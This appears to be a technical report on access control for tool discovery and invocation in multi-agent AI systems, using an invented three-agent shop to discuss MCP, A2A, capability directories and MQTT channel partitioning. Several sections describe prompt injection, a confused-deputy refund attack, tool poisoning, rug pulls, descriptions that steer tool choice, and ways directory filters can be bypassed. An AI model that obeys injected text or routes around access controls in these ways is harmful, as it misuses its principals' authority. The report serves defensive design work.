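# Access control for tool discovery and invocation in multi-agent AI systems

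## How agents find and call tools and other agents

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which resource. AI agents complicate it because they look up tools, and sometimes other agents, while they are running. An administrator can restrict an agent when it looks something up or when it uses what it found, and it is easy to mistake the first kind of restriction for the second.

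An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop until a task is done. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes the loop: the program consults the model to plan, acts on outside software, observes the result and repeats. A tool is a named operation with defined inputs that the agent can ask software to carry out, such as issuing a refund. The model only produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions. A multi-agent system is several agents that pass work to one another and often have different instructions, tools and credentials.

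Discovery is how an agent learns which tools or other agents exist and what they do, and invocation is the call itself. Discovery can happen before a task begins, from a configuration file, but Jimenez and colleagues also count it among the actions inside the agent's loop. An agent that finds its tools insufficient can query a directory during a task and add what it finds to its working set. An administrator who approved the tools at the start may therefore have approved only some of the tools the agent later uses.

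### A support desk with three agents

In an invented example, an online shop runs three agents. The support agent has two tools, `read_ticket` and `reply_to_customer`. The billing agent has `read_invoice` and `issue_refund`. The admin agent has one tool, `delete_account`. Support may message billing, and billing may message admin, but support cannot message admin directly. Customers write the tickets, so the support agent regularly reads text from strangers.

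### Listing and calling a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard by which agents list and call tools. In July, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, the host is the AI application, and a server is a program that offers tools. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client handles traffic with that server alone. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, the host is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. The host also keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs.

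Suppose a customer disputes a charge and the billing agent needs to see the invoice. The agent's host already has the billing server's address, because the base MCP protocol has no way to find servers (directories, discussed later, fill that gap). The client can send its request without opening a session, because MCP's July revision removed both the session and the handshake that opened it. Each request now includes its protocol version and the features the client supports, so any copy of the server can answer it without remembering earlier requests. The client can send a `server/discover` request to learn the server's features in advance, but this is optional. Many descriptions of MCP still begin with the handshake, including Adobe's *Tool Discovery Rules* (2026), which was published in May, before the revision.

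The client then sends `tools/list`. The server answers with an array of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes. The entry for the refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund part or all of a paid invoice",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
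    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "amount_cents"]
  }
}
```

Discovery filtering leaves some tools out of a lookup, so two callers may get different lists. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server return only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, but the server must not change the list from one connection to the next or as a side effect of earlier requests. Adobe's documentation also describes filtering by user role, tenant (the customer organisation an account belongs to), tag, and whether a tool is still experimental.

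The list also expires. In the worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the server marks it as valid for five minutes. Clients can subscribe to change notices, but the protocol does not guarantee that every notice arrives. A host can therefore keep offering the model a tool for a while after the server has withdrawn it.

The host then gathers the lists from all its servers into one registry and gives it to the model. If two servers both offer a tool called `search`, the host should distinguish them, for instance by adding a prefix. The model picks a tool based on the user's request and whatever else is in its context, an arrangement the specification calls "model-controlled". When a tool is unfamiliar, the model has little to go on except its name, description and schema, so whoever wrote the description has some influence over the choice. The specification addresses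 part of this problem by saying that clients must treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on how it behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Once the model picks `read_invoice` and fills in an invoice number, nothing has happened outside the host yet. The message diagram in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) puts the client between the model and the server, so the model never contacts the server itself. The host intercepts the model's output, works out which server offers the tool, and sends it a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.

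Software can intervene at several points along that path. The host can show the call to a person before sending it, and the specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse. If the request is sent over HTTP, the method and tool name also appear in the headers, so a gateway (a server placed between agents and tools) can allow or block the call without reading the body. The server that provides the tool must also apply its own access controls.

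The server runs the operation and returns a result, usually text or structured data, which the host adds to the conversation. If the tool ran and failed, the result carries an error message that the model can use to correct its arguments and try again. Requesting a tool the server does not recognise produces a different kind of error, from which models recover less often. Either way, the model then chooses its next action from a context that now includes the text of the invoice, including anything a customer was able to write on it.

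### Publishing a card and sending a task

Agents find and call each other in much the same way, usually under a different standard. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026. An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a small file at a fixed path on its own web domain. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference lists five required fields: a name, a description, the addresses and formats through which the agent accepts requests, a version, and a set of skills. A full card also specifies how callers authenticate.

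In the shop, the billing agent publishes a card listing skills such as answering questions about invoices and handling refund requests. The support agent's software fetches the card, and its model reads the skills and selects billing for a ticket about a double charge. The software then sends billing a message. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets billing either answer directly or return a task, which has an identifier and a state. The support agent follows the task until it completes, fails, or is canceled or rejected. The task can pause if billing needs more information or someone's authorization. Billing returns the task's output as an artifact, such as a short report on the two charges.

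The main difference from MCP is that the caller learns little about the agent it calls. Ghumare describes that agent as opaque because the caller gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but never sees the agent's tools, memory or plan. Support can read that billing handles refund requests without learning that billing has a tool called `issue_refund`. A `tools/call` request names one operation and supplies arguments that software can check against a schema, whereas a message to another agent can ask for anything in plain prose, and the receiving model decides how to respond. Permission for support to message billing therefore determines very little about what billing may do as a result.

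A2A can also show different callers different lists of skills. An agent's public card is open to anyone, and the agent can keep an extended card, listing more skills, for authenticated callers. The address that accepts work requires authentication, and the receiving agent's server then authorizes each request under its own policy. That policy may take into account the skill requested, the action attempted and the data involved, but the specification leaves the logic to whoever builds the server.

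Cards share a risk with tool descriptions. Ghumare, in the second part of the same guide, points out that a card arrives over the network and enters the client model's context, and advises developers to treat it as untrusted input. The publisher can sign a card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, but not that the organisation behind the key can be trusted with work.

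### Principals, permissions and deputies

Much of the vocabulary of access control is older than language models. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines its terms for agents. A principal is a party that acts and that a system can hold to a policy: a user, an agent, another agent working on its behalf, or a service. A permission allows one specific operation or access, such as reading invoices. Authority is all the resources a principal may reach and all the effects it may produce. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority for a task, under stated conditions.

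Least privilege is the principle that a principal should hold only the permissions its work requires. An engineer can work out those permissions for conventional software by reading the code, but this is harder for an agent because it chooses how to do the task. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both methods produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party. The permissions the task needs therefore depend on the plan. In practice, a designer has to constrain the plan in advance, grant somewhat more than any one plan will use, or issue permissions as the work proceeds.

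Complete mediation is the principle that software checks every access to a protected resource, whatever route it takes. This is also harder with agents, since one action can set off effects in other tools, other agents and outside services. If a support agent asks a billing agent to look into a charge and the billing agent refunds it, checking the message does not replace checking the refund. Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anybody.

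Prompt injection, a recurring failure in these systems, occurs when an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's ticket through the same channel, and it cannot reliably tell which is entitled to direct it. As a remedy, Zhou and Zhang propose the rule that information can inform a decision without gaining any authority over it. For instance, a trusted directory may supply a recipient's address, but a retrieved document cannot approve a disclosure merely because it has entered the agent's context. The rule is sound, but it is hard to build software that makes a model follow it.

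A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf, although they lack that authority themselves. The shop's billing agent could become one. Suppose the text of a ticket leads the support agent to ask billing for a refund the customer is not owed, and billing issues it. The billing agent has permission to issue refunds, and its call to the payment server is well formed. If the payment server receives only billing's identity, it has no basis for rejecting the call. The customer has in effect ordered a refund without the right to do so, and without anyone stealing a password or forging a credential.

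For this reason, designers separate the model, which decides what to attempt, from the component that enforces the limits. A line in the model's prompt such as "never refund more than $50" may well influence it, but the ticket is in the same context and can sway the model the other way. A check in ordinary code outside the model, whether in the host, a gateway or the tool's own server, gives the same result however persuasive the ticket is. Larger systems often split this check between two components. One evaluates the policy and returns a yes or no, and the other enforces that answer, but only on calls that pass through it.

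### Two meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" is confusing in this literature because it has two meanings that are nearly opposite for security purposes. In writing on discovery, a capability is a claim about what an agent can do, and reading the claim doesn't give anyone permission to use that ability. For example, in *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), agents announce their capabilities and search for those of others. MCP uses the word similarly in "capability negotiation", where clients and servers declare which protocol features they support.

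In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable grant that lets whoever holds it perform the operation it names. Agents routinely publish lists of capabilities in the sense of things they can do, but publishing capabilities in the security sense would give readers of the list access to those operations.

The MCP page on tools uses "capability" in both senses. It requires servers to declare a "tools" capability, meaning a feature, and later warns that a handle is "a name, not a capability", meaning a grant. A handle is an identifier that a server gives out so that later calls can refer to the same thing, such as a shopping basket. If the server authenticates callers, it should check on every call that the caller may use the basket, and the identifier alone should not give access. If the server does not authenticate callers, anyone who has the identifier can use the basket, so the identifier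 is in effect a grant. For that case, the page recommends making the identifier hard to guess and letting it expire.

This report uses two terms to separate the meanings of "capability". A capability index is a directory that maps descriptions of tasks to the tools or agents that can do them. A capability token is an unforgeable credential that allows its holder to perform a specific operation. Finding a tool or agent in the index does not give the caller a token to use it.

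### Three questions about each tool

For any agent and any tool, it helps to ask separately whether the agent can see the tool, whether it may call it, and whether it can bring about the same effect some other way. The answers below are for the support agent, assuming that it sees only its own tools and that the shop permits it to call only those.

| Tool | Can support see it? | May support call it? | Can support get the same effect another way? |
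|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Yes | Yes | No need |
| `reply_to_customer` | Yes | Yes | No need |
| `read_invoice` | No | No | Possibly, by asking billing |
| `issue_refund` | No | No | Possibly, by asking billing |
| `delete_account` | No | No | Possibly, if billing passes the request to admin |

The first two columns match in every row, but they depend on different mechanisms. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools available to an agent from the operations it is authorized to perform, and some products implement the two controls separately. In the MCP server configuration that the software company Progress documents, an administrator attaches required scopes (named permissions) to each tool. A client without the right scope does not see the tool in its list. It could still try to call the tool, so the server also refuses such calls and returns an error.

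The third column reads "possibly" because the answer depends on whether billing will issue a refund when support asks for one, whether billing will forward a request to close an account, and whether admin checks who originally requested the closure or only who sent the message. An administrator can't learn any of this from the support agent's tool list, which shows only two harmless tools.

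## Capability indexes: directories of what tools and agents can do

In the invented shop, the support agent can find the billing agent because somebody configured it with billing's web domain. That works for three agents, but in a company with several hundred, an agent often has a task but no information about which tool or agent can do it, so it has to search.

A capability index is a directory of what tools and agents can do, although the literature rarely uses that name. Projects use different names for these systems, and the names are a poor guide to how the systems work. AGNTCY, an open-source project, publishes a "directory", the MCP project runs a "registry", and a Linux Foundation working group is drafting a format called *AI Catalog*. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) treats "index" and "registry" as the same thing, an authoritative system that stores agents'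 identifiers, capability descriptions, trust data and audit logs.

### What a record holds and who writes it

An entry in an AI Catalog needs only an identifier, a display name, a media type (which indicates whether the entry describes an MCP server, an A2A agent or something else), and either the full description or an address where software can fetch it. Keywords, a version number, the publisher's name and evidence of the publisher's identity are optional. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a public network of agents, excludes private keys, unpublished drafts and internal configuration from indexes. The index software may not add capabilities that the publisher did not declare.

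The provider of a tool or agent normally writes its record. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, the MCP Registry verifies a publisher through GitHub or proof that it controls a web domain. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a directory for a single organisation, automatically adds agents built with Microsoft's tools. Neither step checks whether the description is accurate.

### How the AGNTCY directory answers a query

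*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) specifies search in more detail than most. Its design classifies agents by skill, domain and feature. A skill is something the agent can do, and skills form a tree about four levels deep at most, so `nlp.summarization.abstractive` sits below `nlp.summarization`. A domain is the field the agent works in, such as healthcare or retail finance. A feature is an optional trait, such as streaming output or having passed a particular safety evaluation. Publishers can put free-form tags in a record, but the index does not search them.

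Search by category depends on publishers filing similar agents in the same place. Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, fitted all 369 tools from five agent frameworks into a comparable hierarchy without a naming collision. This is decent evidence that such a hierarchy can express what tools do, but it does not show that publishers working separately would choose the same category.

To publish an agent, its developer writes a record, and the software computes a cryptographic hash of the contents to use as the record's identifier. Any edit changes the identifier, so an edited record is a new record. The developer stores the record on a container registry, a kind of server that companies already use to distribute software, and announces it on a distributed hash table, a lookup table split across many machines with no central server.

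A search then takes two steps. The index keeps a list of record identifiers for every skill, domain and feature. The client fetches the lists that its query names and keeps only the identifiers that appear in all of them. It then looks up which servers hold those records, downloads them, and recomputes each hash to check that the contents match. With invented categories and identifiers, a search for retail agents that handle refunds might go like this:

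```
Step 1: from capability to record identifiers
  skill  payments.refunds   {a1, b7, c3}
  domain retail             {a1, c3, d9}
  in both lists             {a1, c3}

Step 2: from identifier to the server that holds the record
  a1   the shop's own server
  c3   a payment company's server
```

The lookup has two steps because records move more often than skills change. If the payment company copies its record to a second server, only the entry in step 2 changes, not the skill and domain lists. Muscariello and colleagues considered mapping skills straight to servers but rejected it because every such move would have required updating the index.

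Every query must include a skill, so the directory rejects a search for everything in the retail domain. This requirement keeps searches fast and prevents anyone from overloading the directory with enormous queries. Domains and features only narrow the results. If a domain list is missing, the directory treats it as universal and returns more records. This is reasonable for a search tool, but the domain filter was not built to keep agents away from certain records. If an administrator used it for that, a fault could give an agent records it was not meant to see.

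### The NANDA index

The NANDA index, a project led from MIT, looks up agents by name instead of by skill. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) sets a target of no more than 120 bytes for each record, which holds an identifier, a name, an expiry time, a signature and pointers to a separate document called AgentFacts. The three web addresses in the paper's sample record total more than 150 characters, so the target seems optimistic. AgentFacts lists the agent's skills, its current network addresses and any certifications. The index operator signs the short record, and credential issuers sign the AgentFacts.

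An agent can therefore revise its list of skills without any change to the index. Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that such short records limit rich search. A client can search AGNTCY's directory for a skill such as "handles refunds" and find an agent it has never heard of, whereas a NANDA client starts with an agent's name and then looks up its skills.

The project has since moved further from capability search. *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web* proposed NandaIndex as a layer that would direct a client to the right directory for a given identity. In July, *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026) dropped that function. A request now contains one identity, such as a domain or an email address, and the reply points to that party's agent card, server description, catalogue or gateway. Capability search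 is outside the draft's scope.

### One query under two identities

An organisation can use its own directory to limit what its agents can find. The simplest way is a bounded catalogue, in which administrators list only approved tools and agents and configure each agent to search nowhere else. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes Agent Registry, a product that could serve this purpose and also lets a company pin tools and specifications and apply rules to its agents' outgoing traffic. The traffic rules are needed because a bounded catalogue does not stop an agent from contacting an outside address it already has.

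Rodriguez uses the lookup key to separate organisations. The software computes the key by hashing an organisation's domain together with the capability path, so a search for refund handling at the shop cannot return another company's agent. The shop's records are not private, though, because any outsider who knows the domain and the path can compute the key and run the same search.

For private records, AGNTCY suggests that an organisation run an internal directory node behind its firewall. The node lists agents that the organisation does not share and connects to outside nodes to find public ones. Policies on the node determine which programs may add records and which may query. In NANDA's 2025 design, the public index instead holds only a pointer to a company's registry, and the company decides what that registry shows to callers.

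A directory can also vary its answers by caller, as MCP servers and A2A agents can. Network engineers call this split-horizon lookup. Suppose the shop runs an internal directory that authenticates each caller, and two of its agents search for `payments.refunds`:

| Caller | What the directory returns |
|---|---|
| Support agent | The billing agent's card |
| Billing agent | The `issue_refund` tool on the payment server |

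The directory has to take the caller's identity from the caller's credentials. If the identity were a field in the query, the model would fill it in, and persuasive text in a ticket might lead the support agent to search as the billing agent.

The result the support agent gets from the index leaves out the refund tool but includes the address of an agent that has it, so the support agent can still ask for a refund. Experiments later in this report test whether hiding a tool changes what agents do. In some published flaws, hidden tools stayed callable.

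The standards include little guidance on how to build such a filter. The *AI Catalog* draft allows a host to vary its catalogue with the caller's identity but leaves the matter out of scope. The 2025 paper by Raskar and colleagues lists split-horizon lookup as a goal but marks it as only partly specified. AGNTCY identifies each skill list by a hash of its contents, so all clients that fetch the same list see the same records. An operator who wants different answers for different callers has to produce them at the node that receives the query.

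All of these filters apply only when a client consults the index, because the calls themselves do not pass through it. Once two agents have made contact through the NANDA index, they no longer need it to communicate. If the shop deletes billing's record, a client that saved the address can keep using it. Under the 2026 draft, a revoked target must not remain usable merely because a cached copy has not expired, but that rule works only if the client's software follows it.

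### What an entry proves

A matching hash shows that a client has received the record a public index pointed to, unaltered, but not that the record is true. If a stranger's record falsely claims that an agent handles refunds, its hash will still match. The threats that Muscariello and colleagues analyse include tampering, forged signatures, outdated lists and floods of fake index announcements, but not a record that correctly identifies an agent's publisher and misstates its skills. Their design does, however, let third parties attach evaluation results to a record.

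A signature, if there is one, adds the publisher's identity. Signing is optional in AGNTCY's directory, and the client's own policy decides whether to accept unsigned records. In the *AI Catalog* draft, the signature covers a block of trust data beside the entry, but not the description or keywords that a model would read. The file that the entry points to is protected only if the publisher also included a hash of it.

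Raskar and colleagues warn in the 2026 draft that an attacker can validly sign an entry without having authority over the identity it names. They therefore require separate evidence, such as proof that the publisher controls the domain or the mailbox. Controlling a mail provider's domain does not count as controlling a customer's mailbox.

None of this establishes that the agent can do what its record claims. Guo and colleagues suggest checking with benchmarks, sandbox trials and endorsements from other agents. In 2025, Raskar and colleagues proposed that credential issuers sign capability claims, with optional outside audits. An issuer's signature is useful if the issuer has tested the claim. In Rodriguez's scheme, the organisation behind an agent signs the claims, so the issuer is vouching for its own agents.

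A match in a capability index does not grant permission to invoke the tool or agent. *OpenAgenet* defines a match as meaning only that a declaration or index record fits the query. The 2026 NandaIndex draft states, "Resolution identifies a target; it does not authorize invocation." Developers can easily confuse matching with authorization. AGNTCY's sample code for coordinating agents searches by skill, passes each result to a function called `meets_requirements`, and invokes the first agent that passes. The developer has to write that function, and a careless version would let the code invoke an agent from the search results without any check.

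### Descriptions that steer the choice

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured how much a publisher's description can influence which tool a model chooses. Each trial gave a model one request and two tool listings, and the model had to call exactly one of the two tools. The listings differed in only one way, such as added praise that made no checkable claim. Every trial was also run with the listings in reverse order.

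Combining four kinds of praise for a tool made GPT-5.4-nano pick it 44 percentage points more often and GPT-5.4-mini 43 points more often. A verifiable specification was about as effective as a single superlative. In three subject areas that Wang held back until the analysis was finalized, the combined praise still added 35 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 31 for GPT-5.4-mini.

A model's preference for a praised tool hardly matters when two tools are equally good, but it is more worrying when the praised tool cannot do the job. Neither model ever chose a praised tool that lacked the region or language the task needed. When the tool's numeric limit, such as a cap on file size, was too small, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Both models also favoured the tool listed first, picking it about 72 points more often when the listings were identical. In an earlier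 exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second.

The main study covers two small models choosing between two tools, and Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data. Larger models choosing from longer lists may behave differently. Wang also used ordinary, unoptimised sales copy, and deliberate manipulation can have a larger effect. In an earlier experiment that Wang cites, Faghih and colleagues (2025) combined several edits to a tool's description and found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the tool over ten times more often.

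An agent's choice of tool can be steered and still pass every permission check. Suppose the billing agent is allowed to use either of two outside services for reading invoices. If a flattering description leads it to choose the dishonest one, it hands over the customer's invoice through a permitted call to a permitted tool.

Wang recommends that registries show capabilities and limits as structured fields, keep sales text away from the model, and vary the order of results. Fields without sales text raised nano's correct choices on numeric limits from 49% to 88%. A warning in the system prompt had a much weaker effect, and affected only one of five models. Wang did not test how a registry would verify the fields, and publishers can enter false numbers in them as easily as in prose.

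*TRUSTDESC* (2026) proposes generating a tool's description from its code instead of having the publisher write it. This addresses invented claims when the code is available. It is harder to do for a tool that runs on its provider's server, because the client usually has no way to know which code is running there.

### Signed definitions and renewed approval

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) addresses two other problems with tool descriptions in MCP. It defines tool poisoning as an attack in which a malicious tool copies the name, description and schema of a trusted one, so that neither the user nor the model can tell them apart. In a rug pull, a provider gets approval for a harmless tool and then changes it. A client that records approval only by tool name will not prompt the user again after the change.

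The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP, has the provider sign a tool's complete definition, which consists of its name, description, schema, version and required permissions. Any change to the definition requires a new signed version. The first time a client encounters a tool, it verifies the signature, asks the user to approve the definition, and stores the version number with a hash of the contents. When the client next fetches the definition, it compares the version number and hash with the stored ones. If the version number is higher, the client asks the user for approval again. If the number is the same but the hash has changed, it also logs possible tampering before asking.

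This is a strong defence against impostors, provided the client has the real provider's public key. ETDI leaves key distribution to the host application, a trusted key registry or a public certificate system. The declared permissions also help whoever decides what to approve, but Zhou and Zhang point out that the services themselves have to enforce those limits.

ETDI is weaker against a provider that turns dishonest. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its backend accepts, so that changing the contract would force a new version. But a server can start copying invoices to a third party without changing the requests it accepts. The signed definition would stay the same, and the client would have no reason to ask the user for approval again.

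## Channel partitioning: limiting who can send messages to whom

Filtering a directory doesn't stop an agent from contacting an address it already has. To restrict that agent, an administrator has to control the paths its messages can take. A channel is a directed path along which one agent can reach another agent or a tool. In the invented shop, support has a channel to billing but none to admin. The direction shows who can start an exchange, although replies usually travel the other way.

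Channel partitioning means dividing the communication paths between agents so that each agent can exchange messages with only some of the others. The phrase is not a standard term. Messaging software vendors write about topic permissions, multi-agent researchers write about topologies, and network engineers call much the same thing segmentation.

### Publish-subscribe messaging

Publish-subscribe messaging lets a program send a message without knowing the recipient's address, which an ordinary web request requires. The sender publishes the message under a topic name to a central server called a broker, which forwards it to every client subscribed to that topic. MQTT is a widely used publish-subscribe protocol designed for devices on slow or unreliable networks.

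Topic names have levels separated by slashes, such as `shop/tickets/new`. A client can subscribe to many topics with a filter, in which `+` stands for any single level and `#` for any number of levels. The filter `shop/tickets/#` covers everything about tickets, and `shop/#` covers the whole shop. A publisher can have the broker retain its latest message on a topic, so that clients that subscribe later still receive it.

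Every message passes through the broker, so it is a good place to enforce a partition. *MQTT-TLS Profile of ACE* (Sengul and Kirby, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, treats each topic as a protected resource. An authorization server gives the client a token that lists the topic filters it may publish or subscribe to. The broker must check each publication and subscription against that list, and the requested name or filter must match a permitted filter exactly or fall entirely within it. For example, a client that may subscribe to `shop/tickets/#` can subscribe to `shop/tickets/new` but not to `shop/#`. If the list is empty, the client cannot use any protected topic.

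MQTT has no way to discover topics, so Sengul and Kirby assume that clients learn topic names elsewhere. Their access control does not depend on keeping the names secret.

### A suggested filter and an enforced partition

EMQX, a company that makes an MQTT broker, has designed a way to carry MCP messages over MQTT. EMQX's *MCP over MQTT* presents the design as an alternative to MCP's existing transports, intended for connected devices and for back-end services that want to use MQTT. EMQX's *Specification* sends different kinds of message to different topics, of which three matter most here:

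```
$mcp-server/presence/{server-id}/{server-name}
    a server announces that it is online
$mcp-server/{server-id}/{server-name}
    a client asks to start work with a server
$mcp-rpc/{client-id}/{server-id}/{server-name}
    tool lists, calls and results
```

When an MCP server starts, it publishes a retained notice on its presence topic with a short description of what it does. Server names have levels too, so the shop might call its servers `shop/tickets/desk` and `shop/payments/refunds`. A client subscribes to presence topics to find servers, sends an opening request to the one it wants, and then uses a remote procedure call (RPC) topic reserved for that client and server. EMQX wrote its specification against the June 2025 version of MCP, so it includes the opening request, a handshake that MCP's July revision removed.

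The broker may suggest name filters to a client when it connects. With the filter `shop/tickets/#`, for example, support's client would see announcements from ticket servers only. A client that conforms to the specification must use the suggested filter, but the suggestion does not stop other software from using a broader one. EMQX acknowledges that a client can subscribe to the presence topics of every server, in which case support's client would also read the refund server's announcement.

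The broker enforces the limit with an access control list of what each client may publish and subscribe to. An administrator can restrict support's client to RPC topics whose server name begins with `shop/tickets/`. The client may still discover that the refund server exists, but the broker will not deliver its calls to that server. EMQX says this is why broad subscriptions are not useful to a client.

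That reasoning holds only if somebody has written the list. By default, EMQX's hosted service allows any publish or subscribe operation that no rule explicitly denies. An administrator can switch it to deny everything the rules do not permit. If the shop kept the default and wrote no rules, support's client would receive its filter, but the broker would still let that client publish and subscribe to the refund server's RPC topics.

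To be safe, the rules also have to identify clients by the credentials they used to log in, because clients can choose their own MQTT identifiers. RPC topics contain this identifier, and EMQX requires a different one for each opening request, but Sengul and Kirby point out that it is unauthenticated.

Topic permissions can only be as precise as the topics. In EMQX's design, one RPC topic carries all of a client's requests to a server, so a topic rule cannot let a billing client call `read_invoice` but not `issue_refund` if the same server offers both. Servers can publish a list of roles with the methods and tools each role may use, and a broker may enforce those roles, but doing so would require it to read the messages as well as their topic names. MQTT.Agent, a draft specification with a similar purpose, gives every tool its own topic for calls. An administrator can then write one publishing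 rule per tool and withdraw access to a tool by changing its rule. However, the draft leaves authorization to the broker, and its protocol works without any rules.

Strict rules can make discovery confusing. MQTT.Agent's *Substrate* describes how some brokers accept a wildcard subscription to agents' cards and then deliver none. The client cannot tell whether there are no agents or the broker has filtered them out, so the draft recommends that client software warn about this ambiguity. Client software must also support looking up a card by its exact name, which may succeed when a wildcard subscription returns nothing.

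Agents can message each other in the same way. EMQX's *How A2A over MQTT Works* describes a scheme that identifies each agent by organisation, unit and name, and provides separate topics for discovery, requests and replies. The shop could put support and billing in one unit and admin in another, then let support publish requests only within its own unit. EMQX's *The MQTT Transport for A2A* adds that logging in to the broker must not replace authorization of each request. If the receiving agent requires access tokens, the sender attaches one to every request, and the receiver validates the token and its scopes before doing any work.

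### Reach that is off by default

A broker's rules cover only the traffic that goes through it. If the support agent's machine can also open ordinary web connections, the agent may be able to reach the refund server directly. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should start with no permission to send data or contact anything. For each task, a policy authority would issue it a narrow, revocable capability token that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose. One token might let support send billing an order number and a disputed amount to resolve a complaint. Support could not use it to send the customer's home address, or to send anything to admin.

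Tran and colleagues trace channel partitioning to network research from 2004 and 2005, including a proposal that computers should be unreachable unless an explicit policy allows the connection. They also draw on Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks, for the argument that a network policy is effective only when all traffic passes through the point that enforces it.

Tran and colleagues pair each agent with a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts the agent's external actions, including tool calls, messages, file access and memory operations. The sidecar can allow an action, redact it, deny it or ask the user. It receives its policy from a control plane that the agent cannot modify. Ordinary code enforces fixed rules, such as which destinations are allowed. A second component judges context, such as whether medical details that are appropriate in a health application should go to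 a restaurant-booking service. They include this component because connection rules can block unapproved services but cannot stop an agent from sharing too much with approved ones.

The paper offers a reference architecture but reports no tests of it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies to get a bad disclosure approved. The sidecar checks what the agent sends but not what it receives, and policies written in advance fit poorly when agents create sub-agents or take up new tools during a task. It is also an open question how specific a capability token should be about data and purpose. Denying unlisted destinations is the most convincing part of the proposal, because it needs no judgement about context and blocks even destinations nobody thought about. EMQX's hosted service, in its default mode, allows access to topics that no rule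 covers.

### Permission to make contact and permission for each request

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system in which users decide who may contact their agents. Each user registers agents with a central service called the Provider and writes a contact policy for each one. *SAGA*'s successor, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), describes the Provider as both a registry and an access control engine. An agent therefore uses the same service to find another agent and to check whether it may contact that agent.

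Billing's contact policy might look like this, with invented names in SAGA's format:

```json
[
  { "agents": "desk@shop.example:support_agent", "budget": 10 },
  { "agents": "*@shop.example:*", "budget": 2 }
]
```

Support matches both rules, and the Provider applies the more specific one, which gives support a budget of 10. The shop's other agents each get 2. An outside agent matches neither rule, so the Provider refuses it.

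The budget is a number of one-time keys. When support asks to contact billing, the Provider checks the policy, deducts one from support's budget, and returns billing's address with one of billing's one-time public keys. Support then connects to billing and presents the key. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each agent combines its own secret key with the other's public key, so both compute the same secret without sending it. Billing uses that secret to encrypt an access token for support. The token contains its issue and expiry times, the maximum number of requests, and a key that identifies support as the holder.

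The Provider takes no part in the conversation that follows. Support attaches the token to every request, and billing checks that the token belongs to support, has not expired and has requests left. If each token covers 10 requests, a budget of 10 keys allows support at most 100 requests before billing's owner has to extend the budget. Zhou and Zhang highlight this separation between permission to make contact and authorization of later requests. A caller can get around a directory filter by using a saved address, but billing ends the session if the caller has neither a valid key nor a valid token.

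Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of misbehaving agent. SAGA blocked seven, including one that was outside the contact policy and one that presented a token issued to another agent. The eighth had a valid token and could communicate until the token ran out. An attacker who takes over a legitimate agent can do the same, and can also use that agent's remaining budget to contact anyone whose policy allows it. Smaller quotas shorten the period of exposure but require more requests to the Provider. The added delay looks acceptable. With a quota of 10 and the two agents and the Provider on three continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to an email task that took about 28 seconds.

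Revocation is less clear. Syros and colleagues say that a token stops working if its holder is removed from the contact list, but the checks they specify for each request cover only the holder, the expiry time and the quota, so billing would need some other way to detect the removal. They also describe the token as scoped to a task, but none of its fields specifies an operation, so a request to explain a charge passes the same check as a request to refund it.

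### Declared channels and the channels the work depends on

Writing a contact policy requires knowing which channels the work needs, and the system's configuration shows this only in part. *MESA* (Li, Domico et al., 2026) distinguishes the channels a design declares from those a running task depends on. The declared channels show which messages are possible, but agents may leave some of these channels unused during a task, and some of the messages they send do not affect the result.

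Li and colleagues measure how much a system depends on a channel by running ordinary tasks with the channel removed, and again with it open but its messages replaced by uninformative filler. If accuracy falls, the work relied on the channel or on what it carried. MESA combines these two measurements with six that describe the channel's place in the network, such as whether messages have another route, and ranks channels by how much harm false information in them could do.

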